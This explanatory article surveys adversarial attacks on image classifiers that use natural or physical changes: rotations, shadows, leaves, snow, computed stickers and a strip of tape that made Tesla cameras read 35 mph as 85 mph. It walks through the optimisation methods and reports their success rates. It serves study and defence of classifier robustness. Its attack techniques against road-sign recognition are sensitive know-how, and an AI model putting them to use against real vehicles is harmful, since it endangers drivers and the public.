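# Adversarial attacks without added noise: how small natural changes to real objects mislead image classifiers

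## How natural changes differ from added noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "washing machine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier return a wrong label, usually for a picture that a person would label correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns those made by computing a faint pattern of noise and adding it to the image file. A turned object, a shadow or a leaf on a sign can also produce a wrong label, and an attacker can search for a turn or shadow that does.

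### What the classifier computes

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, x. A colour image of h by w pixels has 3hw numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Researchers usually scale them to run from 0 (off) to 1 (full brightness). Image files store the same values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers often write small changes as fractions like 8/255. The network turns x into one raw score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's prediction, f(x), is the label with the highest probability, and y is the correct label.

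Attackers mostly track the probabilities rather than the label, because the probability of the right answer changes with every small change to the picture, while the label gives little guidance until it flips. They usually measure this with the loss L(x, y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y for picture x. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows as the right answer becomes less likely.

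### Adding noise to the file

The standard attack leaves the scene alone and edits the numbers. The attacker looks for a second list δ, as long as x itself, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

The condition on the right keeps the change small. The ℓp norm ‖δ‖p measures the size of δ, and the pixel budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three norms and noted that none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

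Budgets for added noise are small. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for noise-resistant classifiers, sets an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour photographs, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Its ℓ2 budget for the tiny photographs is 0.5. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, almost ten times the CIFAR budget. The digits are mostly pure black and pure white, so they stay legible after a change that large. With an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5, however, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier could get right.

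The search for δ relies on calculus. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction at once:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one. Even the single-step attack, at a budget of 0.3, cut the accuracy of an ordinary digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%.

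A small budget has a practical advantage that is easy to overlook. If every picture within ε of a stop sign is still a picture of a stop sign, a researcher can attack thousands of images and count the errors without asking anybody to look at them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, report that the people who introduced the ℓp version of the problem meant it as a toy, one with easy evaluation, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. (One of those people, Ian Goodfellow, is a co-author of the 2018 paper.)

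### Changing the scene

For a natural change the attacker looks instead for parameters θ such that

f(T(x; θ)) ≠ y,

where T is a transformation of the picture or of the scene in front of the camera. If T is a rotation, θ is an angle. If T casts a shadow, θ might hold the positions of the shadow's corners and its darkness. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, state the attack in this general form: maximise the loss over all θ in a set Ω that contains only settings which leave the meaning of the picture intact.

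The formula T(x; θ) also covers added noise, as the special case T(x; θ) = x + θ, so the two kinds of attack differ in what θ may contain. One of Nan and colleagues' examples is occlusion by a patch, where θ holds the patch's position, its size and every pixel value inside it. This change is not mathematically additive, but it is not natural either, because the attacker still chooses the pixel values freely.

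In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue of every pixel in an image by one amount and the saturation by another, leaving the brightness unchanged. The attacker still searches by computer but cannot set each pixel separately, and chooses only two numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A program drew the two numbers at random, up to 1,000 times per image, until the classifier made a mistake. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The experiment used only image files, and some of the resulting colours would be odd on a real animal.

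With a real object, T can be a physical change rather than a formula. If someone turns a mug and photographs it again, nearly every pixel value may change. An attacker can simulate the turn in software, where a thousand attempts take little effort, and then reproduce the best one by hand. The attacker can also move the real mug and watch the classifier's output. A success only in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation may leave out the effects of the lens, lighting and distance.

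Natural changes also lack the automatic check that a norm provides. Hosseini and Poovendran replace the norm with the condition that people see the same object in the altered picture as in the original, which nobody can compute. Researchers have to ask people, or set limits by hand (such as a maximum rotation or shadow darkness) and argue that these are reasonable. Success rates from two studies of natural changes are therefore harder to compare than those from two studies that limit added noise to 8/255.

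### Noise, printed patterns and ordinary material

In an extreme case of adding noise to an image file, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a step of 1/255 that is too small to see. An attacker using such an image has to give the file directly to the classifier.

Like added noise, a printed pattern starts with a computer optimising colours against a model, but the attacker then puts the result on a real object, for example as stickers on a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues call one set of such signs "far from subtle". A driver might take the stickers for vandalism, but the computer chose their colours and shapes to exploit the model's weaknesses, and the attacker needs a printer to make them.

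A natural change uses something already available, such as a branch's shadow across a sign or a real leaf stuck to it, or turns the object slightly. The attacker chooses the place, angle or time of day. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a study of classifiers for aerial and satellite images, lists stickers, shadows, rain and snow, and camouflage as attacks that are physically feasible and look natural. The stickers in such lists can be either ordinary shop-bought ones whose position the attacker has chosen or printed patterns whose colours an optimiser has chosen.

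### One pixel sideways

Pixel budgets fit natural changes badly. For example, an image 32 pixels high and 32 wide might be black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right. If the camera moves slightly so that the edge falls one pixel further to the right, one pixel in every row goes from 1 to 0, the largest change a pixel can make, and the rest stay the same.

The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1.0, the largest possible and almost 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Its ℓ2 size is √96, or about 9.8, because the three colour values in each of 32 pixels have changed by 1. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Yet a person would have to flick back and forth between the two images to notice the change. The ℓ0 count is modest, at 32 pixels out of 1,024, but only because the image is so plain. In a photograph with grass or brickwork, a one-pixel shift alters nearly every pixel, and Gilmer and colleagues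 note that for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm.

Raising the budget does not help. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1.0 allows every possible picture, including pictures of other things. Nan and colleagues note that one can always subtract the original from the altered image and call the difference noise, but an ℓ2 budget large enough to allow that difference may also allow valid images of several other classes. These norms do not measure how different two images look to people. Croce and colleagues, whose leaderboard uses ℓp budgets, describe robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient.

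### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. Results mean little without one.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Having few parameters to adjust limits targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift, which has only two parameters, produced a chosen wrong label in 35.4% of attempts on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success for targeted attacks that could change every pixel. The two studies tested different networks, so the gap is only indicative, but it is what one would expect.

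A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Natural changes are convenient for a black-box attacker because random search over an angle or a hue needs no gradient. A black-box attacker can also find an image that misleads one model and try it on another, which is called transfer.

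The attacker's powers are where natural changes and added noise differ most. Gilmer and colleagues sort them into five action spaces, in rough order of freedom:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Gilmer and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no human can detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade copyright matching |
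| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam e-mail |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Added noise under a small budget comes closest to the first row. Natural changes do not belong there, because anyone who compared the sign before and after would see the shadow. They work because nobody makes that comparison. Most are content-preserving, since the attacker starts from a particular sign at a particular junction and it has to remain that sign. They also have to be non-suspicious, which rules out many content-preserving changes. A heavy crop, for example, keeps the boxing match watchable, but viewers can tell that the picture has been altered. A face disguise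 belongs only in the third row, because the guard never saw the face underneath and there is no original to preserve. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that an attacker who can reach a stop sign would bother with subtle changes when knocking it over is easier.

Weather and bad lighting cause errors without any attacker. *RobustBench* scores accuracy under such accidental corruptions separately, averaging over many kinds and strengths. An attacker instead searches for the worst case within a similar range of changes, and a classifier can do well on average while failing at one particular angle.

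### From spam to photographed printouts

The oldest cases are closer to natural changes than to noise, because they involve ordinary words chosen to get spam past a filter. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at a spam conference at MIT that one learning spam filter could be used to find which words to add to a message to get it past another. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could defeat simple filters by inserting "good words", the kind that appear in legitimate mail.

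Research on adversarial attacks came to focus mainly on added noise after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that tiny computed changes to an image could change the label a deep network gave it, and that the same altered image often misled other networks too. Their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". In this paper and the work that followed, the attacker fed image files directly into the model.

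In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the noise would survive a camera, which had been an open question. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone and ran the cropped photographs through Inception v3. With the fast method and a noise budget of 16 out of 255, the classifier got 36.4% of the photographs right, compared with about four fifths of the photographs of unaltered images. The more refined attacks survived less well. One that steered each image towards its least likely label cut accuracy to 1.0% on the image files, but accuracy rose to 60.0% after printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the noise's dependence on a fine co-ordination of exact pixel values, which the printer and camera disturb. They also showed printouts to a phone app running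 a different model and saw labels change, an early black-box demonstration, though they gave no success rate.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the printout experiment with six images and noise limits from 2 to 16 out of 255. Its attacks compute the loss from the model's outputs on photographs of the printouts instead of on the digital files, and in many cases accuracy drops to zero. So faint noise can still work after being photographed if the attack accounts for the camera, at least on a flat printed square where the attacker controls every dot. A face can't be printed over in this way. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, working at about the same time as Kurakin's group, printed their pattern only on the frames of a pair of glasses, so they had few pixels to work with and changed those by a large amount.

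## Stickers, tape and leaves on traffic signs

A camera in a moving car photographs a traffic sign from a new distance and angle in every frame, so a change to the sign has to mislead the classifier in many different pictures. Signs are still a popular target because they are easier to reach than a car's software. In 2017, researchers found a way to make printed patterns work from many viewpoints. Later experiments attacked one of the same small neural networks with leaves and snow, which don't need to be printed.

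### Averaging over many views

Noise computed for a single image file often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the camera's movement into the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered object x′ that minimises

E_{t∼𝒯} [ L(t(x′), y\*) + λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

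Here t is one simulated view, with its own angle, distance and lighting, and 𝒯 is the range of views from which the computer draws t at random. E is the average over those views. L is the loss for y\*, the label the attacker wants, so a low average means that the classifier returns y\* in most views. d measures how much the altered object's colour differs from the original's in the same view, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

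A program cannot average over infinitely many views, so at each step it draws a batch of them, computes the gradient for each and moves x′ in the direction that helps the attack on average. For a solid object, x′ is the texture, meaning the colouring of its surface, and t turns the texture into a picture of the object. Each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus some background, which makes the gradient easy to compute.

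An attacker who turns an object looks for one angle at which the classifier fails. With expectation over transformation, the attacker instead treats the angle as random and looks for colours that fool the classifier from nearly every angle. The wider the range of views, the larger and more visible the change to the object usually has to be.

The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier from the earlier printout experiments, labels as a rifle. Colour 3D printers are inaccurate, so Athalye and colleagues added random colour errors to the simulated views, along with camera noise and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. They then took 100 photographs while walking around the turtle and moving it about. The classifier returned "rifle" for 82 of them, another wrong label for 16 and "turtle" for 2. Many of the other wrong labels were close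 to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster". For a baseball with a computed surface, the classifier returned "espresso" for 59 photographs, another wrong label for 31 and the correct label for 10. It recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time.

### Stickers on a stop sign

At about the same time, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a speed limit. They could change the sign but not the trees and buildings behind it, and they could use only colours that a printer can reproduce. Their program looks for a pattern δ that minimises

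λ‖M·δ‖p + NPS + E_{xᵢ∼X} [ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y\*) ].

The last term is again an average loss for the target label. The xᵢ are pictures of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from various distances and angles, and others are variations made by cropping or brightening in software. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because simulated views can miss physical effects. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in each picture. M is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by M erases any change outside the permitted areas. The team shaped the mask like graffiti, which most people expect to see on signs and ignore.

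NPS, the non-printability score, comes from the work on glasses by Sharif's group. For each colour p̂ in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours p′ that the printer can produce, and then adds up the products:

NPS = Σ_p̂ Π_p′ |p̂ − p′|.

If p̂ matches a printable colour exactly, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. A colour far from every printable colour adds a penalty.

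The team used two searches to place the stickers. In the first, the mask covered the whole sign, and the program measured the change by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. The strong changes clustered where the classifier was most vulnerable. The team then drew a sticker-shaped mask over those areas and searched again with the ℓ2 norm.

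The team attacked two small networks it had trained. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 common US signs and classifies 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a collection of German signs, with US stop signs swapped in, and classifies 95.7% correctly. The attacks were meant to make LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45" and GTSRB-CNN classify it as "speed limit 80". For the stationary test, the team photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. For the drive-by test, it fixed a phone to a car, filmed while driving at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame.

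| Change to the stop sign | Network | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no result given |
| Black and white blocks | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high, but they come from few images, and some of the successes were narrow. With the black and white blocks photographed from 5 feet away at 45°, LISA-CNN gave the target label a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The lettered stickers failed to produce the target label in five photographs, four of them taken from only 5 feet away.

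Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every photograph by hand, so that the sign sat in the frame much as it had during the search. When they cropped at random, the blocks produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The label was still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and a wrong label could be dangerous on a road even if it isn't the target label.

A car's camera records whole scenes rather than cropped signs, so the car needs an object detector, a program that finds signs as well as naming them. Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested the altered signs on two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and reported that neither was fooled, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt's group then adapted the method to attack YOLO, though only in stationary tests.

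Stickers also mislead networks other than the original two. Eykholt and colleagues put one printed sticker on a microwave, and Inception v3 labelled the microwave a phone in nine of ten photographs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used the stop-sign method to compute patches against GTSRB-CNN. The patches transferred to networks that had not been used to compute them. Accuracy on German signs fell from 96% to 50% for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and from 99% to 59% for ViT-B/16, a newer and larger design.

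The black and white stickers look like graffiti, but they are still a printed pattern, because a computer used the network's internals to choose their position and content. Someone without that access would not know where to put them. A later attack, *The Outline of Deception* (2025), puts its patches at the edge of the sign, where they are less obvious, but an ordinary object would not need to be hidden this way.

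### Two inches of black tape

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes 18 months of work on driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Before moving on to a piece of tape, the researchers built their own classifier around a webcam and computed stickers that made it read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. The classifier read the sign correctly when they placed the stickers at random.

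They then showed the sign to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars read speed limits with a camera from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and displayed them to the driver. McAfee had no access to Mobileye's model, but the stickers worked almost at once, and the display showed 85 mph. The researchers kept removing stickers to see when the effect would stop. They got down to a single strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3, and the display still showed 85 mph.

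On a Tesla with the right software, the cruise control could set its speed from the sign. When the driver double-tapped the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. As far as McAfee could tell, only the first version of that cruise control allowed this.

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published in February 2020. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that more recent versions handled such cases, and a 2020 car with the latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car "very limited". Mobileye also argued that the altered sign could fool human drivers, and that the camera was meant to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving, according to Claims Journal (2020). A spokesperson added that self-driving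 cars would supplement cameras with other sources, such as crowdsourced maps, in a statement quoted in News Sniffer's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*. McAfee's Steve Povolny did not expect attackers to try the trick soon, telling reporters it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before cars are truly autonomous, according to Fortune (2020).

Mobileye's point about human drivers affects whether this result counts as an adversarial example. The strip of shop-bought tape lengthens the middle bar of the 3, which makes it look a little more like an 8. The altered sign is an adversarial example if drivers still read it as 35, but a forged sign if they also read it as 85. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it, which suggests that they read 35, but this was an informal remark and not an experiment. Drivers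 also have context when the digits are unclear, because an 85 mph limit would be implausible on most roads.

The search for the tape's position began with computed stickers. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) skips that stage and searches only for where to place one or two plain black or white stickers. Placing them in the same positions on every tested sign made LISA-CNN misread all of the signs, in some cases with 90% confidence. The stickers were added digitally to Google Street View images. Using plain stickers requires very little computation, and a natural object can replace them.

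### Leaves and snow

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Anthony Etim and Jakub Szefer (2024) pasted images of leaves onto pictures of traffic signs. They used one picture each of a yield, stop, turn right, pedestrian crossing and merge sign, and images of a maple, an oak and a poplar leaf. A program tried each leaf at every position on a grid where it fitted inside the sign's outline. It varied the leaf's size, using a square patch that covered between a tenth and half of the sign's area, and tried eight rotations, 45° apart. LISA-CNN classified every resulting image. For each pair of sign and leaf, the program kept the image that LISA-CNN misclassified with the highest confidence.

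This is an untargeted black-box attack that needs only the network's predicted labels and confidence scores. The table lists the predicted label for each pair, and the network's confidence where that label was wrong.

| Sign | Maple leaf | Oak leaf | Poplar leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | correct | correct | correct |
| Stop | pedestrian crossing (59%) | correct | correct |
| Turn right | pedestrian crossing (63%) | signal ahead (42%) | added lane (38%) |
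| Pedestrian crossing | signal ahead (78%) | signal ahead (80%) | signal ahead (82%) |
| Merge | pedestrian crossing (97%) | pedestrian crossing (97%) | pedestrian crossing (97%) |

The attack succeeded for 10 of the 15 pairs. No leaf worked on the yield sign, and only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign. In their introduction, Etim and Szefer mention misclassified images "having confidence values of 97%". This figure is the network's confidence in its wrong answer for the merge sign, not the attack's success rate.

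Nine of the ten errors turned one yellow, diamond-shaped warning sign into another. These signs differ only in the symbol in the middle, and a leaf can cover much of it. Stop and yield signs have distinctive shapes, which may be why they were misclassified less often. Eykholt and colleagues suspected something similar when their altered right-turn sign was classified as other warning signs. But if the leaf hides the symbol, a driver might not be able to read the sign either, and Etim and Szefer did not test whether people could.

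Etim and Szefer looked for an explanation in the edges that image-processing software finds in each picture. Successful leaves changed the brightness of those edges by 7.5% on average, against 3.7% for unsuccessful ones, and they suggest that such measurements could help to detect attacks. The individual cases give little support to this idea, since the oak leaf on the turn right sign succeeded with a change of 0.1%, while the maple leaf on the yield sign failed with 7.2%.

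The study shows that a search over position, size and rotation can be enough to mislead LISA-CNN, without computing any colours. It doesn't establish whether a real leaf would do the same, because the leaves were digital images pasted onto five pictures, with no wind, change of viewpoint or shadows. The network also has only three convolutional layers (layers that respond to small local patterns), and its designers built it for research, not for use in a car.

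In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2025) had three AI image generators draw nine lumps of snow and pasted them onto Street View pictures of the same five kinds of sign. LISA-CNN misread 43 of the 45 combinations of lump and sign, and both exceptions were on the yield sign. It had misread the stop sign with only one of the three leaves, but misread it with all nine lumps of snow, six times as a speed limit. Finding the best spot for a lump on the stop sign took about an hour and a half, but starting the search near the spot that had worked for the first lump cut this to about 13 minutes.

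The network again classified the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing every time, with 96% to 97% confidence, almost exactly as it had with leaves. Its error seems to depend on the symbol being hidden, and hardly at all on what hides it. Etim and Szefer used only digital images, partly because altering real street signs can be dangerous or illegal. The obstructions in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) are also digital.

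### Rust, dirt and fading

Old signs also fade, rust and collect dirt. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of signs, about half of them damaged, to add realistic damage to a clean sign. A short list of numbers, the style code, controls what the damage looks like. Using only the classifier's confidence scores, the attack varies this code at random, keeps the version that most lowers confidence in the right answer, and repeats with larger variations until the label changes.

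The attack's average success rate across eight networks was 91% on one collection of sign images and 93% on another. Irshad and colleagues also printed a damaged "50" sign and photographed it with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. They show photographs that the classifier misread but give no success rate for the printed sign.

The damage looks natural, but an attacker cannot make rust grow in a chosen shape and would have to print a pattern that imitates it. Real damage is much less harmful. An ordinary classifier in the same study correctly read 90.1% of signs with real damage, whereas for almost any sign, the search could find a damaged version that the classifier would misread.

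### Whether people notice

Some attacks rely on looking ordinary to people, but researchers often assume that they do without testing it. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 described their attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 included no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

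Li and colleagues then used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of vehicles, some clean or with harmless paintwork and others carrying one of five published attacks. They asked 126 participants to look at each picture for 2.5 seconds and rate its naturalness from 1 to 5. Clean vehicles averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77.

These scores were for computed patterns on vehicles, so they provide little direct evidence about a leaf on a stop sign. The more useful finding is that distance, angle and light could raise an attack's rating by up to 35%, and that two of the attacks changed places in the ranking at some distances and angles. A single flattering photograph is therefore poor evidence that an attack looks natural.

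In a smaller test on signs, Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate the realism of real signs and three kinds of attack, also from 1 to 5. Real signs scored 4.17, generated damage 3.66, laser beams 2.17 and simulated shadows 1.66. The simulated shadows scored lowest even though real shadows are common on streets, but they had simple geometric outlines. The participants had unlimited time and about half had a background in computer vision, so they were probably harder to fool than a passing driver.

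Etim and Szefer make a different argument for leaves, based on plausible deniability. Anyone who notices a computed sticker can tell that a person put it there, but a leaf could have blown over from a nearby tree, so an observer has no reason to suspect an attack. This partly answers the objection from Gilmer and colleagues that an attacker might as well knock the sign over, since a wet leaf is less obvious than a fallen sign. But the leaf has to stay where the attacker put it. Etim and Szefer concede that wind or a thaw can undo the snow attack and that drivers may notice a heavily covered sign. Wind can presumably dislodge leaves too.

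An attacker can more plausibly deny placing a leaf if it misleads the classifier in many positions. If it works almost anywhere on the sign, the wind could easily have put it there, but the wind will then cause the same errors without any attacker. A leaf that has to be at one spot and angle starts to look deliberate if it stays there through a windy week. Etim and Szefer report only the most confident error for each pair of sign and leaf, not the share of positions that caused errors.

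## Rotation, shift and viewpoint

An attacker can also change the classifier's label without attaching anything to the object, by tilting the camera, moving it slightly to one side or photographing the object from an unusual angle. These changes have only a few parameters, so researchers can try almost every setting and count how many cause errors.

### Turning and shifting a flat picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a simple version. A program turns the image file around its centre by an angle θ, then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where

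u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Most of the new positions fall between the points of the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring values. It cuts off whatever leaves the frame and fills the gaps with black.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. They set these limits by hand to keep the altered picture similar to the original. People would notice a 30° tilt but still easily recognize the object.

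The team compared three searches. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and succeeds if the classifier gets any of them wrong. The worst-of-10 search draws ten settings at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Both need only the classifier's outputs. The gradient search is a white-box attack that starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, adjusting the two shifts and the angle instead of the pixels.

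The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks of the time under each search. The ImageNet network was ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Images | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

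Even without an attacker, randomly rotating and shifting each CIFAR-10 image once lowered accuracy from 93% to 61%. Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did. The grid search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24.7% with rotations alone and to 66.2% with shifts alone.

Rotations and shifts mislead classifiers even when the frame doesn't cut off any of the object. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, and trained new networks on the bordered images. The grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

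Some images are much more fragile than others. In CIFAR-10, 20% of images were classified correctly under all ten independent random combinations of rotation and shift, whereas fewer than 1% would have been if every image were equally likely to fail. Most images caused errors at only a small share of the 775 combinations tested, but a sizeable minority did so at a fifth of them or more. There can also be gaps between the angles that cause errors, so a classifier may misread a photograph at one angle, read it correctly at a slightly larger one and misread it again at a still larger one.

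### Why ten random tries beat the gradient

Gradients usually work well for attacks that add noise, but they were nearly useless for finding rotations and shifts that mislead a classifier. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random rotation and shift, and trying ten random combinations lowered it far more.

To see why gradient search did worse than trying ten random settings, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images against the angle and the sideways shift. The surface had many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the label. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest to its starting point and stops there. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. Ten random settings are spread across the surface, so one of them is more likely to hit a high peak.

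The small number of parameters probably makes gradient search less effective. An attacker adding noise to a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 3,072 values, so some small change usually still increases the classifier's loss, but an attacker rotating and shifting the image can adjust only three. An attacker can search three parameters exhaustively, so anyone who tested a classifier only with gradient search would conclude that it was much more robust than it is.

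### Training on turned images

Networks that Engstrom and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ noise did badly against rotation and shift. The grid search cut accuracy from 80.2% to 6.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 98.7% to 1.2% for the MNIST network, well below the 26% that the ordinary MNIST network scored under the same search. When the team combined noise with rotation and shift, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

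Training on randomly rotated and shifted images helped much more on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are small, than on ImageNet. Accuracy under the grid search rose to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it rose by only 1.5 points, to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76% to 66%.

A better method was to draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each training image and train on the one with the highest loss. This raised ImageNet accuracy under the grid search to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs, but made training about six times slower. The team also tried voting, where the network classifies several randomly turned and shifted copies of a picture and returns the most common label. With both methods together, the best networks reached 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network,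 voting raised accuracy only from 3% to 8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points.

### Turning the object itself

Turning a bus can bring its roof or underside into view, which rotating a photograph of it cannot do. To search through these turns, researchers use a renderer, a program that makes a picture from a description of a scene's shapes, surface colours, lights and camera. The attacker changes numbers in the description, renders the scene again and gives the new picture to the classifier.

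In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how an object's pose affects the Inception-v3 classifier, using 30 detailed 3D models of things found near roads, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. They varied three rotations (yaw, pitch and roll) and three position parameters, including distance from the camera. In an initial check with ordinary views of the models, Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% correctly, slightly more than its usual score on ImageNet photographs.

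They then drew poses at random, with any rotation and a wide range of distances. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the poses correctly. The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

The 3.09% is the share of possible poses that the classifier could handle, and is not a measure of how often it would fail in traffic. Few buses on the road are upside down, and some of the poses put the object very far from the camera or too close to it. Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people, but did not measure how many. The classifier did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side.

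A second test started from random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The median smallest change that caused an error was 8.0° of pitch, 9.2° of roll or 10.3° of yaw. A sideways move of 2 pixels or a 5.4% change in the area the object took up in the picture could also be enough. But because the starting poses were random, many were probably already close to being misclassified. A bus in a standard side view may tolerate a larger turn.

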